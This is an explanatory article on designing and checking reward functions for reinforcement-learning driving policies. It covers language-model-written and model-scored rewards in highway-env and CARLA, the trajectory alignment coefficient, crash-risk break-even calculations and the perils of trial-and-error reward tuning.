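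Even when agreement is high, the model and the people could also both miss the same problems. Full races lasted 10 to 30 minutes, so GPT-4.1's input left out most of the driving it judged.

Racing also differs from road driving because the track has no pedestrians, oncoming traffic or traffic lights, and close passing is part of the sport. The limits allowed as much contact as the worst copy of GT Sophy had, so a policy could meet them and still collide. Ma and colleagues also ran 100 races per policy and kept only the middle half by performance. This makes sense for comparing typical results, but it leaves out the worst races, where a safety assessment would start.

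### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Training one GT Sophy policy takes about ten days, so rejecting bad rewards before training saves time. The filter in the Gran Turismo system does this with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They note that judging a reward by the policy it produces takes a lot of resources and can fit the reward too closely to one learning algorithm or simulator.

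The coefficient needs a set of recorded drives in pairs, with a judgement for each pair about which drive was better. The new reward function scores the same recordings. In the Gran Turismo version, the coefficient is

σ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / number of pairs.

The score is 1 if the reward ranks the same drive higher as the judge does in every pair, −1 if it always ranks the other drive higher, and around 0 if it agrees with the judge no more often than chance.

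The simple highway-env reward again serves as an example, with a weight of 0.4 on speed and 1 on collisions. A person has compared five pairs of ten-second clips, and the numbers are the average reward per second.

| Clip the person preferred | Reward | Other clip | Reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m/s, no crash | 0.16 | 30 m/s, crash in the last second | 0.30 | No |
| 30 m/s, no crash | 0.40 | 30 m/s, crash in the last second | 0.30 | Yes |
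| 30 m/s, no crash | 0.40 | 24 m/s, no crash | 0.16 | Yes |
| 24 m/s, no crash | 0.16 | 20 m/s, no crash | 0.00 | Yes |
| 24 m/s, no crash | 0.16 | 26 m/s, crash in the last second | 0.14 | Yes |

Four pairs agree and one does not, so σ = (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. With a collision weight of 10, the two kinds of crash clip drop to −0.60 and −0.76, every pair agrees, and σ rises to 1. The coefficient reveals the fault without any policy training, but only because the first pair is included. Without that pair, the faulty reward would also have scored 1. Every pair also counts equally, so preferring a crash to safe driving lowers σ no more than a disagreement about speed does.

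Muslimani and colleagues' original version also allows for ties. It divides the same difference by √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P and Q are the numbers of agreements and disagreements, X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. If the person had rated 24 and 20 metres per second equally, σ would be 2/√(4 · 5), or 0.45. Potential-based shaping does not change this version's result if the drives have the same distribution of starting states, which may not be true of clips from different moments of a race.

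A reward that ranks single drives exactly as the judges do can still favour a dangerous policy. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Most people would rank these outcomes in the same order. But a policy that crashes in one drive out of ten has an expected return of 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4, so the reward favours it over staying parked. The same is true of any crash rate below one in six. The coefficient can also measure agreement on such mixtures of outcomes, but only if somebody asks the judges to compare them.

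The coefficient seems to help people who write rewards by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a small game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone saw the returns for 15 pairs of clips, and six of the eleven also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed successfully an average of 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. But the groups were tiny, and the 20 percent average had a standard error of 20 points, which is what five people would produce if one wrote a nearly perfect reward and the other four wrote useless ones. The work was still tedious, with an average of 44 adjustments in one group and 50 in the other.

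The Gran Turismo search collected too few preferences for the coefficient to filter machine-written rewards reliably. Ma and colleagues pooled 400 of GPT-4.1's preferences and tested how well the coefficient predicted which reward would lead to the preferred policy. Its predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 preferences. Each search collected 10 per round, so the filter could use only 30 in the fourth and last round. Ma and colleagues concede that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

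More preferences would not solve every problem. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) reports a robotics experiment in which learned rewards that ranked recorded demonstrations more like the true reward did not always train better policies. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they adjusted the weights of two weaker rewards to match their best one. The adjusted rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one on recorded races, but after retraining, one of the two policies collided more than before, though it finished in better positions.

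## Language models that score driving directly

A language model can supply the objective without writing code. At each step of training, a program describes the situation to the model or shows it an image, and the model's rating becomes the reward. The policy therefore learns to maximize the ratings, unlike in the Gran Turismo search, where a vision-language model ranked policies after they had finished training.

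People find it easier to recognize dangerous driving than to define it in a formula, and a model trained on human text and images may have picked up some of that ability to recognize it. But nobody can read a model-scored reward the way they can read code. An engineer who reads REvolve's winning code can find the line that makes waiting as bad as crashing. In a model-scored reward, a similar flaw would be somewhere in billions of learned parameters, and an auditor could only look for it by testing situations and checking the scores.

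The scores may also be hard to reproduce. Reward code returns the same number for the same input, but a chat model's output usually varies somewhat at random, and a new version of the model may score differently. Rating also takes far more computing time than writing reward code. The code takes a handful of model calls per round, whereas a policy that trains for 50,000 steps needs 50,000 ratings. The finished policy drives without the model, so slow ratings lengthen training but do not delay braking.

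### A score based on speed and time to collision

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tried this in highway-env with Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, two open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. After each action, the model received the action's name, along with the car's speed and its time to collision with the vehicle ahead in its lane, both before and after the action. The model returned a score from 0 (very unsafe or inefficient) to 10 (excellent). Its instructions were to put avoiding collisions first, keep to about 30 metres per second if safe, and value smooth, human-like driving.

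These two numbers give the model very little information for judging the driving. A car two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap is not closing. Neither number shows whether the car cut in front of someone while changing lanes. The policy also receives the times to collision for the lanes on either side, so it has more information than the model that scores it.

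Anvar and colleagues divided the score by 10 to get s and combined it with the simulator's own reward R, which also lies between 0 and 1. They did this in three ways:

- Dense: R + s
- Averaged: 0.5R + 0.5s
- Centred: R + (s − 0.5), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

In a made-up example, a car at 28 metres per second is catching up with slower traffic. It can slow down to 26, which the model scores 8, or speed up to 30, which it scores 3. The values of R use highway-env's default weights and rescaling, again without the bonus for keeping right.

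| | Slow down to 26 m/s | Speed up to 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward R | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Model's score s | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dense | 1.63 | 1.23 |
| Averaged | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Centred, after rescaling | 0.81 | 0.62 |

R is slightly higher for speeding up, but the model's score reverses the order. With these weights, going from 20 to 30 metres per second adds only 0.27 to R, so a three-point difference in the model's score outweighs it. A slightly overcautious model can therefore have a large effect on speed.

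The last two rows are the same for any R and s. The centred sum runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 means adding 0.5 and halving, which gives 0.5R + 0.5s. The dense reward is exactly twice this rescaled sum. If Anvar and colleagues rescaled the full range, all three methods rank policies identically, and any difference between the averaged and centred results comes from chance or implementation details. The dense results could also differ because some learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards.

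### What the scores did to the driving

The policies trained in highway-fast, a version of the highway task that takes less computation, and then drove 100 episodes in each of three environments. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision after 50,000 training steps. The speed score in brackets is 0 for an average speed of 20 metres per second and 1 for 30.

| Reward | Highway | Highway-fast | Merge |
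|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward only | 89 (0.68) | 79 (0.64) | 73 (0.74) |
| Qwen, dense | 91 (0.32) | 89 (0.26) | 90 (0.30) |
| Qwen, averaged | 57 (0.78) | 57 (0.73) | 54 (0.79) |
| Qwen, centred | 80 (0.70) | 79 (0.60) | 74 (0.73) |
| Gemma, dense | 95 (0.23) | 91 (0.22) | 91 (0.39) |
| Gemma, averaged | 99 (0.26) | 96 (0.21) | 98 (0.34) |
| Gemma, centred | 97 (0.22) | 96 (0.20) | 97 (0.37) |

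In the averaged Qwen result, adding the model's scores cut the highway success rate from 89 to 57 percent, but this drop may partly reflect variation between training runs. The centred reward, which should be the same reward, reached 80 percent. That 23-point gap is too large to come from the choice of 100 test episodes, so the two training runs probably produced quite different policies. Anvar and colleagues report a single training seed, 42, for the baseline and describe no repeated runs. The three columns do not independently confirm the result either, because each row seems to come from one trained policy.

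Gemma's results are much more consistent. In all nine cases, the Gemma policy had fewer collisions than the baseline and drove far more slowly. Anvar and colleagues conclude that small language models are systematically biased towards caution. That fits Gemma's results well, but the averaged Qwen policy was faster than the baseline in every environment.

### Why slow driving pays

On the highway, the averaged Gemma policy drove at about 22.6 metres per second, compared with 26.8 for the baseline. Anvar and colleagues point out that the other cars pull away from a slow car, which leaves fewer vehicles for it to hit. In 40 seconds, a car travelling at 22 metres per second falls 120 metres behind traffic travelling at 25. The simulated drivers also brake for a slow vehicle ahead. On a real motorway, faster traffic would keep arriving from behind, and some of those drivers would be less attentive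 than the simulated ones.

The baseline, which used no language model, also became more successful as it slowed down. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, its highway success rate rose from 63 to 89 percent while its speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.68. A heavier collision penalty in the hand-written reward might have slowed the car just as Gemma's scores did, but Anvar and colleagues did not test one. It is therefore unclear whether Gemma's scores reflected any understanding of traffic or only favored low speed.

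The two models also drove cautiously. When Gemma chose every action itself, it avoided collisions in 91, 94 and 75 percent of episodes in the three environments, but its speed scores were 0.07, 0.05 and 0.14, and it never changed lanes. In one example, the car was driving at 25 metres per second with a time to collision of 6 seconds in its lane. The prompt described anything above 3 seconds as clearly safe and gave a target of around 30 metres per second, yet both models kept the speed unchanged. The prompt may have contributed, since it also allowed slowing down when the model was unsure. Larger models might follow the speed instruction better.

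### Turning an image into a reward

Most image-based rewards use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that matching images and captions get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity measures this for an image vector u and a text vector v:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A robot told to put a carrot in a bowl can use the similarity between the vectors for its camera image and that instruction as its reward.

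"Drive safely" works less well as a description because safe driving has no particular look. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, therefore described the bad outcome and rewarded the car for looking different from it:

r = 1 − sim(image, "White car collides with a blue car").

The experiments used highway-env, with realistic pictures of cars in place of its plain rectangles, because CLIP's training data probably contained few collisions between rectangles. A second version used a video model on the latest 30 frames. In a third, a program wrote sentences about the time to collision, and a text model compared them with a description of a collision. The table shows how many of 17 test drives lasted 30 steps without a collision. Training used only the lightest traffic.

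| Reward | Training traffic | Denser | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, bad outcome | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Image, good outcome | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Video, bad outcome | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Video, good outcome | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Text, bad outcome | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Text, good outcome | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Constant reward, no model | 17 | 15 | 9 |

Describing the bad outcome did at least as well as describing the good one in every setting. But a constant reward of 0.2 per step survived, which uses no model, tied with the image and video versions in two of the three settings. Even the largest gap between them, 14 drives against 9, could be due to chance.

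The constant reward is purely a survival bonus, like the one highway-env's rescaling adds, and LORD's reward also includes a survival bonus. If the similarity rises from 0.2 on an open road to 0.3 in a crash, LORD's reward drops only from 0.8 to 0.7, which is small compared with the reward lost from all later steps. For the good outcome, Ye and colleagues used the similarity itself as the reward. With the same similarities, that reward would be 0.2 or 0.3, so irrelevant changes in the image would make up a larger share of it. Their comparison therefore changed both the formula and the sentence, so subtracting from 1 may explain part of LORD's advantage.

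LORD did much worse in CARLA. When Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) retrained it there for *VLM-RL*, its policies averaged 0.17 km/h and completed none of the test routes. In CARLA, unlike in the highway task, the policy can stop, and a parked car rarely looks like a collision. Three other CLIP-based rewards, which described good outcomes, also produced policies slower than 1 km/h, as did a hand-written reward that gave −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. All of these rewards lacked an effective incentive to move. When Huang and colleagues added a speed reward to LORD, its policies completed 67 percent of the test routes, but 92 percent of the episodes at the end of training contained a collision.

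### Letting the image set the speed

VLM-RL, the system that Huang and colleagues built, compares each image with a good and a bad description:

C = 0.5 · sim(image, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 · sim(image, "two cars have collided with each other on the road").

It rescales C so that −0.03 or less becomes 0 and 0 or more becomes 1. The target speed is this number times the maximum speed, and the speed reward is

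1 − |v − v_target| / v_max.

For example, if the maximum is 30 km/h and C is −0.015, the target is 15 km/h. A car at that speed gets 1, and a car that stands still or drives at 30 km/h gets 0.5. On a road that looks clear, a stationary car gets 0, which removes the incentive to stand still. The reward is then multiplied by three terms for lane position, heading and steadiness, and completing the task earns a separate reward. People wrote most of the formula, and CLIP influences only the target speed.

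Huang and colleagues trained policies in one CARLA town with 20 other cars and tested them on ten routes there, with three training runs per reward. Policies trained with VLM-RL completed 93 percent of the routes at an average of 19.3 km/h, and those trained with the best hand-written reward completed 73 percent. These figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers tested the best saved policy from each run. At the end of training, 68 percent of VLM-RL's episodes still contained a collision, compared with 76 percent for REvolve's reward. The relative difference between these two rates matches the 10.5 percent reduction in collision rate reported in the abstract.

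Using both descriptions clearly helped. VLM-RL completed 75 percent of the routes with only the good description and 77 percent with only the bad one, so describing bad outcomes instead of good ones, as LORD does, made almost no difference here.

Neither sentence mentions leaving the road, so C barely changed when the car did so in one recorded drive. Someone had to anticipate this error and add the lane-position term to catch it.

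CLIP always gives the same image the same score, but a different version of CLIP can produce very different driving. Huang and colleagues tried four sizes, and the largest gave the best balance of speed and safety. The second largest led to a policy that drove at about 2 km/h, and the third largest led to the fastest policy, which had the most collisions. An auditor could not have predicted these differences from reading the two sentences.

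### Adding a model that describes the danger

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next system, keeps the CLIP comparison and adds Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model that can describe what is happening over several frames. This context matters when a pedestrian at the kerb may be waiting or about to step out.

A small object detector first checks the camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals. If it finds any, Qwen3-VL looks at the last few frames and writes a sentence such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then scores the image:

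D = 0.5 · sim(image, clear road) − 0.5 · sim(image, Qwen3-VL's sentence).

If the detector finds nothing, D is 0. The program adds D to the original score C, and the rescaled total sets the target speed as before.

One weakness is that CLIP measures how well the sentence fits the image, regardless of whether the sentence describes a danger. If Qwen3-VL correctly wrote that a pedestrian was waiting on the pavement, a close match would lower the target speed just as it would for a pedestrian in the road. The prompt includes ten standard descriptions, mostly of risky situations, which makes descriptions of harmless ones less likely but still possible.

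Qwen3-VL rated about one frame per second on its own graphics card. Rating a million steps, the length of VLM-RL's training, would take more than 11 days at that speed. The detector reduced this work by sending the model only 11 to 66 percent of frames, depending on the traffic. A separate process adds the ratings to stored steps later, so the simulated car does not have to wait for them.

Skipping frames seems to help the driving too. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rate every frame, the success rate fell from 57 to 30 percent and collisions per drive rose from 0.2 to 0.5. They attribute this to ratings that arrived too late and to noisy warnings on empty roads, such as a warning that a vehicle might suddenly appear. However, they trained this version only once.

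### Fewer collisions, but few completed drives

For the main tests, the researchers added 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars and retrained every method. Each row of the table covers three training runs and ten routes, or 30 drives. A collision ended the drive.

| Reward | Routes completed | Collisions per drive | Mean impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, with a speed incentive | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
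| Hand-written, for smooth control | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 km/h |
| LORD | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL completed 17 of its 30 drives and had 6 collisions, while the better hand-written reward completed 15 and had 15 collisions. VLM-RL had 3 collisions, but half of its drives ended because the car got stuck or left its lane.

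DriveVLM-RL's collisions were slower on average than VLM-RL's, but both averages are based on very few collisions. The spread that Huang and colleagues report for DriveVLM-RL's collisions is consistent with 0, 1 and 5 collisions in the three training runs, which would mean that one of the three policies crashed in half of its drives.

VLM-RL's success rate in this town had been 93 percent in the earlier study, when the only other road users were cars. Heavier traffic explains part of the drop to 40 percent, but probably not all of it, because the retrained VLM-RL policies also did worse on empty roads. They completed 77 percent of the routes there, compared with 100 percent in the earlier study.

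Performance fell much further in towns where the policies had not trained. Across four such towns, DriveVLM-RL completed an average of 5.8 percent of the routes, compared with 6.8 percent for VLM-RL and 14.3 percent for the policy trained with the hand-written reward for smooth control. DriveVLM-RL's crashes had the lowest impact speed in all four towns, but it almost never reached the destination.

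Huang and colleagues also removed the collision penalty to see whether the image scores alone would teach the car to avoid people. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist no longer ended the drive either. DriveVLM-RL averaged 476 such collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for the hand-written reward, but at the end of training 27 percent of its episodes still included at least one. Collisions with vehicles still ended the drive, so the policy still had an incentive to avoid them.

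In another single-run test, they removed the reward terms for speed, lane position, heading and steadiness and trained on the image scores alone. Collisions fell to 0.1 per drive and the success rate fell to 40 percent. They attribute this to "defensive stagnation", meaning that the car stays nearly still to keep its safety score high. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because the car averaged 14.0 km/h, almost as fast as with the full reward, and its few collisions happened at an average of 9.5 km/h.

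## Checking a reward function for faults before training

Reward code has an advantage over a model's ratings: anyone can work out what it would pay for a given drive without training a policy. Knox and colleagues used this to develop eight checks, which they applied to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. As a procedure, the checks run as follows:

1. Mark every term that rewards a way of driving instead of a result. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Such terms are reward shaping, so they need either a form that is known to be safe or a good argument that they do no harm.
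2. Think of two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, and calculate the return of each. If a car that crashes halfway to its destination scores more than one that stays parked, the reward is faulty.
3. Calculate how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. Compare that rate with a risk that people accept.
4. If a trained policy does something odd, calculate the return of that drive and of the same drive with the odd part removed. A higher return for the odd drive points to a loophole. In one racing game, the cars took poor lines through the track because the reward paid them to stay in the middle.
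5. List the outcomes that matter, such as passenger comfort, and look for any that the reward leaves out.
6. Look for outcomes that the reward counts twice. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both charge for the same dented bumper.
7. Ask where the weights came from. If somebody adjusted them until the policy drove well, they may only suit the conditions of those trials.
8. Write down the whole task, including the discount factor, the length of a step and the events that end a drive. A collision penalty of 10 has a very different effect if the car can carry on driving after the crash.

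A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning. Looking for loopholes usually requires a trained policy, but the other checks can be done before training.

### What the checks found in published rewards

People wrote all the rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether it was safe. Only one of the ten fully described the reward, the discount factor, the step length and the events that ended a drive.

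Returns could be estimated for nine of the ten rewards, both for a car that crashes halfway and for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return, including the original CARLA reward. Under that reward, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 500 points for distance and 3 for its gain in speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

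The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but they still tolerated a lot of crashes. One was for crossing intersections. It gave about 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for standing still until time ran out and −10.1 for a crash halfway across. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and standing still score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore has the higher expected return unless more than 16.5 percent of attempts end in a crash.

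The stricter of the two, from a system for driving through crowds called LeTS-Drive, favoured driving as long as the car crashed in no more than 3.8 percent of drives, or about once per kilometre. (The crash return printed in the paper's appendix does not match the reward formula, but recalculating it still gives 3.8 percent.) Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times as far per crash.

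That comparison is very rough. The LeTS-Drive routes were only about 40 metres long and full of pedestrians, so a crash rate per kilometre makes them look worse than ordinary roads. The figures for human drivers count only crashes reported to the police. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Lenient crash penalties serve a practical purpose early in training, when a policy crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward would reflect the risk that people accept.

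Language models may have learned from published reward code and could plausibly repeat its faults, but this needs evidence. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing robot rewards, offers a related measurement, the distance between rewards written by Claude Opus 5 and the benchmarks' own rewards, which the model did not see in its prompt. A distance of 0 means that two rewards lead to the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten robot-arm tasks, the model's rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmarks' rewards, while random rewards were 0.65 from them.

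Two good rewards for the same task should be similar, so the similarity does not show that the model copied anything. But the benchmarks are public, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have seen some of the material in training. A better test of copying would use tasks whose published rewards have known faults and count how often a model reproduces those faults.

### A crash-risk calculation for one reward

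The revised highway reward from Han and colleagues' example, which Claude 3 Haiku probably wrote, is short enough to check by hand:

r = 0.6·collision + 0.2·speed + 0.2·lane.

Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane and poor visibility makes 15 metres per second the safe speed. It can slow down to 15 or continue at 25. Each second then gives one of three rewards:

- Safe at 25 metres per second: 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0
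- Safe at 15 metres per second: 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8
- Crash at 25 metres per second: 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

A crash gets the lowest reward in this order, but training maximizes the sum over the drive, so a fast car that crashes can score higher than a car that slows down and arrives safely. Forty slow seconds add up to 32, and forty fast ones add up to 40. A fast car that crashes in second 33 has collected 32.4 by then.

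To find the acceptable crash risk, assume that the slow car never crashes, that the fast car has the same probability q of crashing in every second, that a crash ends the drive and that there is no discounting. The fast car's expected return is

(1 − 0.6q) · (1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰) / q.

The fraction is the average number of seconds the car drives, including the second of the crash, and the bracket before it is the average reward per second. The result equals 32 when q is about 1.15 percent, which gives a crash probability over 40 seconds of 1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰, or 37 percent. If the fast car crashes in fewer than 37 percent of drives, driving fast earns more reward on average.

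Discounting makes the reward more tolerant of crash risk, because it reduces the value of the seconds that a crash would cut off. The threshold is 39 percent with a discount factor of 0.99 per second and 66 percent with a factor of 0.9.

The earlier version, the minimum of the three terms, favoured reckless driving more than the revision does in this situation, even though it gave a crash a lower score, 0. Under the minimum, a slow car travelling at 15 metres per second is limited by its speed term to about 0.03 per second, so it earns 1.2 in 40 seconds. A car that drives fast for two seconds and crashes in the third earns 2. Fast driving therefore earns more even if a crash at some point in the drive is practically certain.

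The same calculation works for highway-env's hand-written reward. With the Farama Foundation's default settings, the reward for each second in the right-hand lane without a crash is 1.0 at 30 metres per second and 0.73 at 20 or below. The reward for a crash at 30 is 0.33. The table shows the highest crash probability per drive at which the faster option still has the higher expected return.

| Reward | 25 m/s instead of 15 | 30 m/s instead of 20 |
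|---|---|---|
| Model-written, minimum | over 99.9% | 0% |
| Model-written, weighted sum | 37% | 0% |
| Hand-written, default | 29% | 48% |
| Hand-written, not rescaled | 90% | 98% |

Some thresholds are zero because both model-written rewards give the same value at 20 as at 30. The hand-written reward keeps rising with speed up to 30, so driving at 30 can score higher than driving at 20 even when almost half of the drives end in a crash. When the safe speed is 15, however, the hand-written reward is slightly stricter than the model's weighted sum. Neither the human's nor the model's reward is safer in both situations, and every threshold above zero is far too high for a real car.

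Lowering the threshold requires a large change to the reward. In the weighted sum, driving at 25 instead of 15 gains 8 points over a full drive. For the faster speed to score higher on average only if it causes fewer than one crash per 1,000 drives, a crash would have to subtract about 8/0.001 = 8,000 points. It currently subtracts about 20, nearly all of them points the car would have earned in the rest of the drive. A reward limited to values between 0 and 1 cannot include a penalty of 8,000, so the weight on speed would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.0005 instead. Even then, with drives of 40 seconds, one crash per 1,000 drives is a crash every 11 hours of driving.

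### Automated trial and error

An engineer who keeps adjusting a reward until the trained policy drives well is designing it by trial and error. A program that asks a language model to revise the reward after each training run does the same thing faster. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward can be overfitted, so that it works with the learning algorithm and training time used in the trials but not necessarily with others.

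Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how large this effect can be. They used a small grid game in which an agent must avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

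Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Then they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Chance differences between training runs also lower such correlations, but when they retrained agents 1,000 times on some of the rewards with the largest differences, the differences remained. With one reward, agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps of their training without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

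Switching the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best reward was a simple one that gave 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the game in an hour. Sixteen submitted one whose best policy fails in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count all 15 as cases of overfitting. This definition is broad,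 because the submitted reward might still have been better with the other two algorithms.

The participants' comments help explain the faulty rewards. Most participants (83 percent) ranked the four states by how good each one was and assigned rewards in that order. One person gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. The highway reward has the same problem, because it ranks single seconds sensibly but ranks behavior wrongly when those seconds are added up.

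The game is tiny and does not involve driving, so the correlations cannot be applied to CARLA or highway-env. But the experiment shows that a reward can score best in a comparison because it suits the learning algorithm. Han and colleagues kept the algorithm and its settings fixed, so their 22 percent improvement applies to that setup. Retraining with the same reward but a different algorithm, discount factor and training length would show how much of the improvement remains.

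Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true objective. They also accept changing the objective itself if designers learn something about what they want by watching the policy. An automated loop could follow the same rule by having people fix the terms for crashes, arrival and other outcomes and letting the model revise only the shaping. With potential-based shaping, even a bad revision would leave the best policy unchanged, though it could still slow training.

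### Checks that a program can run

The simplest automated checks are unit tests, short programs that call the reward function with a made-up situation and compare the output with the correct one. A test could confirm that a crash always scores less than waiting behind an obstacle. REvolve's winning reward would have failed this test because it scored both at −1. Other tests can vary one input at a time and check that the reward changes in the right direction, which should catch errors such as a reversed operator. Someone still has to think of the situations to test, and the highway reward above would have passed a test of single steps.

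Tests on whole drives can catch that kind of fault. CARD, a system for writing robot rewards, stores successful and failed attempts from earlier rounds. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, it checks whether a new reward scores the successes above the failures and does not train a policy on a reward that fails. This check would catch the highway reward's fault if the stored drives included a slow, safe one and a fast one that crashed after second 32. If all the stored crashes happened early, the faulty reward would pass. Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient also depends on the drives collected.

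The benefit of CARD's check is hard to judge from the comparison. CARD scored lower than the other methods, but it trained on one reward per round while they trained on eight, so it used about a tenth of their simulation steps.

The crash-risk calculation is easy to automate too. A program can run a few scripted drives, add up the rewards and solve for the break-even probability, but people have to supply the drives and the limit on that probability.

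Scripting bad behaviour and checking its score can also reveal some loopholes before training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this with the hand-written rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. One scripted robot hopped while facing backwards and another rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies on rewards meant for walking and crawling. For driving, the scripts could include a car that never moves, one that drives in circles and one that accelerates until it hits something. If any of them scores close to a good drive, training may produce the same behaviour.

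Scripts only cover loopholes that somebody has thought of. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for driving situations in which a reward is likely to go wrong, so that the designer can correct it. In experiments with a simulated designer whose true reward was known, this led to better rewards than picking situations at random or picking those that looked difficult. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a road with only two human-driven cars.

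Comparing a new reward with an existing one is of limited use as a check. In the robot experiments with Claude Opus 5, the distance between a model's reward and the benchmark's had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy performed. Over further rounds of revision, the policies improved, but the rewards did not generally get closer to the benchmark's. A reward may therefore be good even if it looks unusual, and it may share the faults of any published reward it resembles.

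### Language models as reviewers

A language model could also check the reward code for faults, and some systems already include a similar step. RF-Agent has a model rate the design of each reward and uses the ratings to decide which ones to develop further. In the comparison of robot methods, RF-Agent did not consistently beat methods without such ratings, but that result concerns the whole search and does not show how many faults the ratings caught. To measure this directly, researchers could plant known faults in reward code, such as a missing penalty or too high a score for a crash, and count how many the model finds and how often it objects to sound code.

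GPT-5.2 diagnosed excessive penalties in the CARLA steering experiment only after the retrained policy had failed. Finding the same fault from the code alone is harder, and a reviewer may share the writer's misunderstanding of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a related failure, in which a vision-language model scored video clips whose camera angle hid the result it was meant to judge. People noticed and re-rendered the clips.

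A language model is probably more useful for suggesting test cases than for approving a reward. It can propose two drives that the reward might rank wrongly. A program can then calculate both returns, and a person can see at once whether the resulting ranking makes sense.

### Decisions that need a person

Calculation alone cannot determine how many crashes are acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least give the reward weights a basis other than tuning. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. But someone would still have to put a price on frightening a passenger or blocking an ambulance, and passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians may disagree about that price.

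Whether a reward term measures an outcome or a driving style can depend on where the car is. Some US states require drivers to keep right except when passing. In those states, the lane term in the highway rewards measures whether the car obeys the law, while elsewhere it is a shaping term that encourages a driving style.

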